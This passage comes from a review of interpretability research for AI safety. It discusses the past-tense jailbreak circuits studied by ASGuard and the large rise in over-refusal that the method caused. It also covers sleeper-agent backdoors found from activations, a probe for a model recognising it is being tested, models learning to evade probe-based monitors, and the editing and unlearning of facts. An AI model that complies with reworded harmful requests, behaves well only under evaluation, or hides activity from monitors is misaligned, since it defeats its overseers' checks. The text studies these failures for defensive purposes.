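1. They started from 100 harmful requests and identified two groups. In one, the model refused the present-tense version and complied with the past-tense version. In the other, it refused both.
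2. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each group, treating the past-tense prompt as the clean one and the present-tense prompt as the corrupted one.
3. They kept the heads that appeared only in the circuits for successful jailbreaks. Every MLP appeared in the circuits for both groups, so none stood out.

This comparison gives more specific results than a general search for components that matter to refusal. An existing method for finding safety heads, when applied to Llama, often found heads that appeared in both groups' circuits but less often found the heads specific to the past tense. A map of the model's general safety mechanism might therefore not show a particular weakness.

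Setting the selected heads' output to zero reduced the weakness only modestly. The researchers then trained a scaling vector *s* for each head, which turns individual numbers in the head's output up or down:

$$H' = H \odot s$$

Here *H* is the head's output and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists number by number. Everything else in the model stayed fixed, and the training rewarded refusal of the harmful requests. In the final stage, they fine-tuned the whole model to refuse with the scaling in place, then removed the scaling. They wanted the model to learn to refuse without relying on the vulnerable heads.

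The table shows how often each model complied with harmful past-tense requests. The last two columns show over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses, on a benchmark of prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones.

| Model | Heads found | Original | Heads zeroed | Heads scaled | Full method | Over-refusal, original | Over-refusal, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
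| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 42% | 29% | 13% | 8% | 28.9% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 51% | 41% | 37% | 8% | 12.9% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9 | 38% | 34% | 26% | 19% | 70.5% | 88.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10 | 28% | 22% | 17% | 9% | 43.5% | 69.2% |

The full method greatly reduced the weakness and left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged, whereas scaling alone cut Gemma's accuracy from 72.2% to 50.3%. But over-refusal more than doubled in Llama and rose more than fivefold in Qwen, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that ASGuard minimises it. The over-refusal benchmark is deliberately difficult, so the rate in everyday use would probably be lower.

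The main test also used past-tense versions of the same 100 requests the researchers had used to find the heads and train the scaling, so it provides little evidence about new requests.

### How much the circuit contributed

The most informative check is a control in which Park and colleagues applied the same training to ten random heads that had appeared in none of the circuits. These are the results for Llama, along with two strengths of ordinary fine-tuning:

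| Method | Complies with harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42% | 28.9% |
| Scaling random heads | 25% | 43.3% |
| Fine-tuning, 5% refusal data | 21% | 50.8% |
| Scaling the circuit's heads | 13% | 66.2% |
| Full method, circuit's heads | 8% | 66.8% |
| Full method, random heads | 5% | 89.0% |
| Fine-tuning, 30% refusal data | 3% | 80.3% |

Scaling random heads achieved more than half the reduction that scaling the circuit's heads did, and it increased over-refusal much less. Much of the benefit must therefore come from training the model to refuse, whichever heads the training adjusts. The choice of heads mattered more clearly in the full method, which made the model refuse 89% of the harmless prompts when applied to random heads.

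The methods in the table lie close to a single trade-off between the two kinds of error, similar to the one *There Is More to Refusal* found with steering. Interpolating linearly between the two strengths of ordinary fine-tuning gives about 72% over-refusal at ASGuard's level of protection. ASGuard has 66.8%, so using the circuit appears to have reduced over-refusal by about five points in this model. Zeroing heads gives clearer evidence that the circuit is real, since removing the selected heads lowered compliance by 4–13 points across the four models, compared with only 1–2 points for random heads.

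In Llama, the only model tested for this, ASGuard's protection also transferred to other attacks. Training on past-tense requests alone reduced compliance from 15% to 1% on one unrelated type of jailbreak and from 30% to 15% on another. The researchers found four heads behind one of these attacks and two behind the other, but only one of the six was among the 11 past-tense heads. The transfer therefore more likely reflects a general increase in refusal than a repair to a shared mechanism.

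Probes gave modest support for the idea that the selected heads detect tense. The best head distinguished past from present with 76.56% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Another head's accuracy rose from 71.88% to 73.44% after ASGuard, which the researchers interpret as a sign that it had become more specialised. All three percentages match multiples of 1/64, so if the test used 64 prompts, the rise means that one more prompt was classified correctly.

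ASGuard helps explain a failure that people had already found by testing models' behaviour, but it does not try to predict which new past-tense requests will succeed. That would be a useful test, because the original Llama complied with 42% of the requests and a simple check for past-tense verbs could not separate those from the rest. A researcher could start with the two groups of prompts that ASGuard compared, measure the selected heads on new requests before the model answers, and check whether the measurements predict compliance better than a probe does.

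### Hidden aims and awareness of tests

Refusal is visible in a model's behaviour, but a model could also conceal an aim during testing and act on it later. Results on detecting such concealment come mainly from activations instead of circuits. Barez and colleagues cite work from 2024 on "sleeper agents", models with deliberately implanted backdoors. Standard behavioural tests missed the deceptive behaviour, but MacDiarmid and colleagues could detect it from the models' activations.

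This is evidence that a model's internal values can reveal things its behaviour doesn't show. But the case was favourable, because the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for. An aim that arose by accident during training might have a less distinct internal signature, or none that resembled the planted examples.

Barez and colleagues consider behavioural tests, probes and automated investigations by language models promising for auditing models before release. They mention circuit discovery instead for monitoring a model while it runs and for checking whether its written reasoning matches its computation. They also report that tools for reading activations have so far given automated auditors no clear advantage over auditors that only write prompts and study the responses. One such tool is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another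 model's activations.

Developers have also used probes in their own safety evaluations. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an example from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model was behaving well because it recognised that it was being tested. It trained a linear probe to identify this recognition, and the probe detected it 8–17% of the time during the evaluations.

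A result like this can change how much weight an evaluation deserves, even though it does not predict any particular failure. The probe can't establish that recognising the test caused the good behaviour, because a model might recognise a test and behave as it would have anyway. The probe's accuracy also depends on the examples used to build it, which may not cover every way a model could represent "this is a test".

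### Whether to rely on circuits for safety

The main argument for looking inside models is that behavioural tests only sample what a model might do. If a model passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, its true failure rate on such inputs could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The tests provide even less evidence about a failure whose trigger none of them contains. Examining the model's internals might reveal the mechanism behind such a failure before anyone finds the input that activates it.

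Barez and colleagues sketch a hypothetical circuit monitor. As a model writes, software would trace how its features influence one another, and a second model would check for dangerous patterns, such as features for a weapon activating features for its ingredients. If it found one, the system would stop the answer and call for human review. They list three obstacles: deciding which of millions of features to watch, avoiding alarms on legitimate reasoning, and coping with models that learn to hide the activity being monitored.

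Others argue that simpler tools work better for now. According to Astral Codex Ten, attempts to use maps of features for practical tasks such as lie detection have generally failed to beat simpler methods. Compute is another reason to prefer simpler tools. Barez and colleagues note that training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours, and the largest current models have far more parameters. Patching results are also harder to interpret in many newer models, which route each token through a few of many alternative MLPs, called experts. Patching one layer can change which experts run later, so the researcher may be measuring the effect of that switch along with the effect of the patched value.

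However, training a model against a probe can make the probe unreliable. In a scenario described by Astral Codex Ten, a developer penalises a model during training whenever a probe detects some concept. If the concept helps the model earn reward, training may move it to a direction that the probe doesn't read. The probe would then stop detecting the concept while the behaviour continued. A monitor based on how the model causally uses the concept might be harder to evade, but circuits can also have alternative routes, and nobody has shown that a circuit monitor would be more reliable under the same training.

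Barez and colleagues expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term because it can diagnose failures that behavioural tests miss. They also conclude that it cannot guarantee safety alone and should be one layer of protection among several. The circuit studies of jailbreaks and backdoors support the conclusion about its limits better than the claim that it is indispensable. In each study, researchers knew about the failure from the model's behaviour, or had put it there themselves, before they looked for a circuit. The sleeper-agent result is closer to the evidence needed to show that mechanistic analysis is indispensable, but obtaining it did not require a circuit.

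Barez and colleagues are most cautious about claims that a danger is absent. They imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and reports finding no deception circuit, when the circuit could be in the other 70%. A team that examines a transcoder or another substitute model could also miss a mechanism that exists only in the original model. Even if the team removed a known dangerous circuit, a backup could still produce the same behavior. They recommend that auditors state exactly what they covered, for example that they found no deception circuit among the components and connections with the top 10% of attribution scores.

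## Using a circuit to repair a failure

Predicting a failure and repairing it are separate achievements, although researchers sometimes cite success at one as evidence of the other. A text search for "keys" flagged most of GPT-2 small's failures on the name task but didn't identify anything in the model to change. Ordinary fine-tuning made Llama 3.1 8B refuse more past-tense jailbreaks but didn't identify which requests would have succeeded. Zhao and colleagues already knew the answer was wrong when they corrected a calculation by setting a multiplication feature to zero.

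Repair still seems a natural way to test a circuit, because if a component causes a failure, changing that component should be a good way to fix it. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model reveals an administrator's password whenever the prompt starts with a secret trigger. An engineer uses causal tracing to find the MLP that contributes most to the password, then edits its weights so that the model ends its reply instead. This assumes that the best place to change a behaviour is where tracing located it.

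### Editing facts where tracing located them

Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested that assumption in 2023 in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. Their main editing method was ROME, which Meng and colleagues had introduced along with causal tracing. ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP, *W*, as a memory. A key vector *k* identifies the subject, and *W* turns it into a value vector that carries information about the subject. The edit adds a matrix Δ so that the same key produces a new value:

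$$(W + \Delta)\,k \approx v^*$$

The method chooses *v*\* to make the model give a new answer. For example, an edit could make the model complete "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Sweden".

For each fact, Hase and colleagues compared two measurements at nine layers. One was the tracing effect, or how much of the right answer's probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs around that layer. The other was the success of an edit at that layer, where *p* is the probability of the new answer:

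$$\text{edit success} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises this probability from 0.02 to 0.95 scores 0.93 / 0.98, or about 0.95.

Larger tracing effects did not go with more successful edits, as they should have if tracing identified the best place to edit. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, while the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the total by only 0.1 percentage points, to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13).

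These figures partly reflect how well ROME worked at almost every layer. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the same pattern appeared with other editing methods, another model and another set of facts. Across four editing methods and five versions of the editing problem, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

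Those versions included erasing a fact and strengthening one the model already knew. The version closest to tracing forced the model to give the right answer when the subject's vectors contained noise. Tracing was most informative for that version, but using the same early-to-middle layer for every fact still worked better than choosing a layer based on the tracing results.

### How an edit can work in another place

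Tracing and editing can point to different layers because tracing measures which layers carry a fact when the model runs normally, while an edit changes what a layer writes to the residual stream. After an edit, a layer that normally contributes little to the answer can write enough to override the others.

Suppose layers 14–18 together raise the logit of "Spain" by 4, and an edit to layer 6 raises the logit of "Sweden" by 9. The model may now answer "Sweden" even though the later layers still promote "Spain". Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to do so. They did not test this explanation directly.

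Hochman and colleagues offer a related explanation. They found that several layers must process a subject's vector, so an edit could succeed by changing one of these steps even if the fact isn't stored there.

A successful edit does not show where the model stored the original fact. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) nevertheless concludes that models store medical knowledge mainly in shallower layers, because its edits worked best almost exclusively in layers 4–8 of the ranges tested. This result is a good reason to edit those layers, but it is not evidence that the model originally stored the knowledge there.

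### When random heads work just as well

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how a convincing repair can give false support to a claim about where a behavior is located. Wang and Veitch studied Alpaca-7B, an early chat model with 1,024 attention heads, on a benchmark of questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions. An earlier method used probes to choose the 16 heads whose outputs best distinguished truthful from untruthful answers, then added a fixed vector to the output of each chosen head to make the model more truthful.

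With this method, the chosen heads worked much better than random sets of 16 heads. But the probes and the added vectors came from the same activations, so a head whose probe did badly would also tend to get a noisy vector. This biased the comparison against the random sets.

Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, changing the chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning every layer's attention output. But edits to random heads were often just as effective, so the success at the chosen heads is not strong evidence for that location. The researchers then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these edits matched full fine-tuning, although none of the five heads had scored highly on the probes.

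Training can evidently create a behaviour in a head that previously had no special role in it. Some claims about location could still be right, and probes are weaker evidence of a mechanism than patching. But a circuit found by patching needs the same control, because an optimised edit could also succeed outside that circuit.

### Removing facts from the layers that look them up

Knowing what a component does may be more useful than knowing how much it affects the output. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) tested this by removing or changing facts in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. It built on Geva and colleagues' account of factual recall, which separates looking up facts about a subject from extracting the one that answers the prompt.

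Editing the extraction step might block only one way of asking for a fact, since the model could still look the fact up and output it through another route. Editing the lookup step should affect every format that depends on it.

To find the lookup layers for facts about athletes, the researchers trained probes to read each athlete's sport. They chose the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply, roughly layers 2–8. For more varied facts, they used path patching to find the components that wrote the answer, then the MLPs that fed into those components. They compared these lookup MLPs with components chosen by causal tracing or attribution patching, which rank components by their effect on the output. In each case, they fine-tuned only the selected components.

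The table shows results from an attempt to make the models forget which athletes play basketball. Each multiple-choice question offered four sports, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Weights trained | Basketball, original format | Basketball, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
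| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

Attribution patching seemed to remove the facts completely until the format changed. Editing the lookup MLPs worked in both formats, but it outperformed training the whole model by much less than it outperformed the methods based on output effects.

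Scores below 25% also suggest that the models had learned to avoid the answer "basketball", which isn't the same as forgetting who plays it. A second experiment avoids this problem by assigning wrong sports to 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports. On multiple-choice questions, models with edited lookup MLPs gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere.

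### Testing whether the knowledge returns

A model that no longer outputs a fact may still store it. To test for this, Guo and colleagues retrained the model on the correct sports for half of the athletes whose facts had been edited, then tested it on the other half. One athlete's sport should give no information about another's, so improvement on the second half suggests that the model still stored the original facts and retraining restored access to them.

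Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. This is good evidence that the lookup MLPs are a better target than the components that causal tracing selected.

There is weaker evidence that researchers need to locate the lookup step at all. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that training random components, random MLPs, all MLPs or the whole model gave competitive results on the same test. They tuned learning rates separately only for the lookup MLPs, causal tracing and the whole model. The random components used the setting chosen for causal tracing, which may have put them at a disadvantage in the other tests. On the more varied facts, retraining recovered at most 7% of the information whichever method was used, so it could not distinguish between the methods.

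Probes supported the main result. They could still recover the original sport almost perfectly from early layers after edits guided by output effects, and they recovered it least often after edits to the lookup MLPs. But the researchers had used similar probes to choose those MLPs, so this evidence is less independent than the evidence from the change of format.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In most removal experiments, nobody knows where the model stored the information. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by controlling where it was stored. The researchers trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, who were divided into groups. Training on each group could change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights, so the details to remove and the details to keep were stored in separate weights.

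Existing removal methods often stopped the models from stating the details but changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the information back. When given the true locations, even a simple method removed the details and resisted those attacks. Correct localization can therefore make a large difference. However, this was a favourable case because the two sets of details were planted in separate weights. Facts that a model learns in ordinary training may overlap much more.

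*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compared different models using the same data and the same three removal methods. With every method, models that represented the unwanted and wanted knowledge more separately lost less of the knowledge they were supposed to keep. Precise localization may therefore not prevent side effects if the same weights are used for both kinds of knowledge.

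Recent evidence also counts against choosing a location by its measured importance. Boglioni and colleagues cite 2025 work by Lee and colleagues, who found that targeting the parameters chosen by localization methods did not cause removal to succeed.

Newer results on editing facts are mixed. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports better and more specific edits at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared editing layers chosen by causal tracing with editing the last three layers of Gemma 3. With tracing, the score for fine-grained generalisation rose from 70.90 to 75.01, but the score for preserving related knowledge fell from 19.83 to 17.43. The other three scores changed by less than half a point.

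Findings also differ on whether the best layer to edit depends on the fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) finds that most facts share the same best layer. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026), the best layer for carrying an English edit over to Hindi ranged from layer 4 to layer 24, and the most common best layer was best for only 27 of 82 facts. The second paper judged layers by how well the edit's internal effect matched the one needed in the other language, so the two results do not directly conflict.

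### What a repair must show

A successful repair shows that intervening at that location can change the behaviour. The repair should also pass three tests to support the claim that the circuit identified a special location.

**The repair should work better than the same change made to random components.** The random components should match the circuit's in type and total number of weights, and researchers should tune the training equally carefully for both. They should try several random selections, because Wang and Veitch found that some single heads worked far better than others. ASGuard's results with random heads show why these controls matter.

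*SCAN* (2026) uses a circuit to choose what to edit and reports better results than its competitors on almost every measure after 1,000 successive edits. This does not show that the circuit caused the improvement unless the methods differ only in where they make the edit. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (2025) trains a mask to select components that support correct mathematical reasoning, then updates only those. Comparing updates that differ only in location is equally important here, because extra training might improve the answers wherever it takes place.

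**The repair generalises to unseen prompts.** The test prompts should include new cases of the failure, new formats, and paraphrases of the prompts used for the repair. A repair can fail this test even when its location is suitable. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, edited models that start with a masked answer and fill it in over several steps. Edits at the usual early-to-middle MLPs worked for one-token answers but became much less reliable as answers got longer, because the training had covered only the fully masked answer and the model also had to work from partly completed ones. Adding partly completed answers to the training largely fixed the problem without moving the edits. If the aim is to remove knowledge, the test should also include attempts to recover it.

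**It leaves other abilities intact.** An edit to one fact should leave similar facts about other subjects unchanged, and a repair to refusal should not change how the model responds to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. General benchmarks can miss this kind of damage, such as ASGuard's over-refusal. Barez and colleagues note that early editing methods such as ROME substantially damaged general abilities, and that newer methods have reduced this damage. AlphaEdit, one of the newer methods, reduces it by constraining the change to the weights, so fewer side effects do not necessarily mean better localization.

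Researchers should compare side effects at the same level of repair. If editing the circuit fixes 90% of failures and lowers accuracy elsewhere by 5 points, while editing random components fixes 70% and lowers it by 1 point, neither location is clearly better. Strengthening the random edit until it also fixes 90% would show whether editing the circuit lowers accuracy less.
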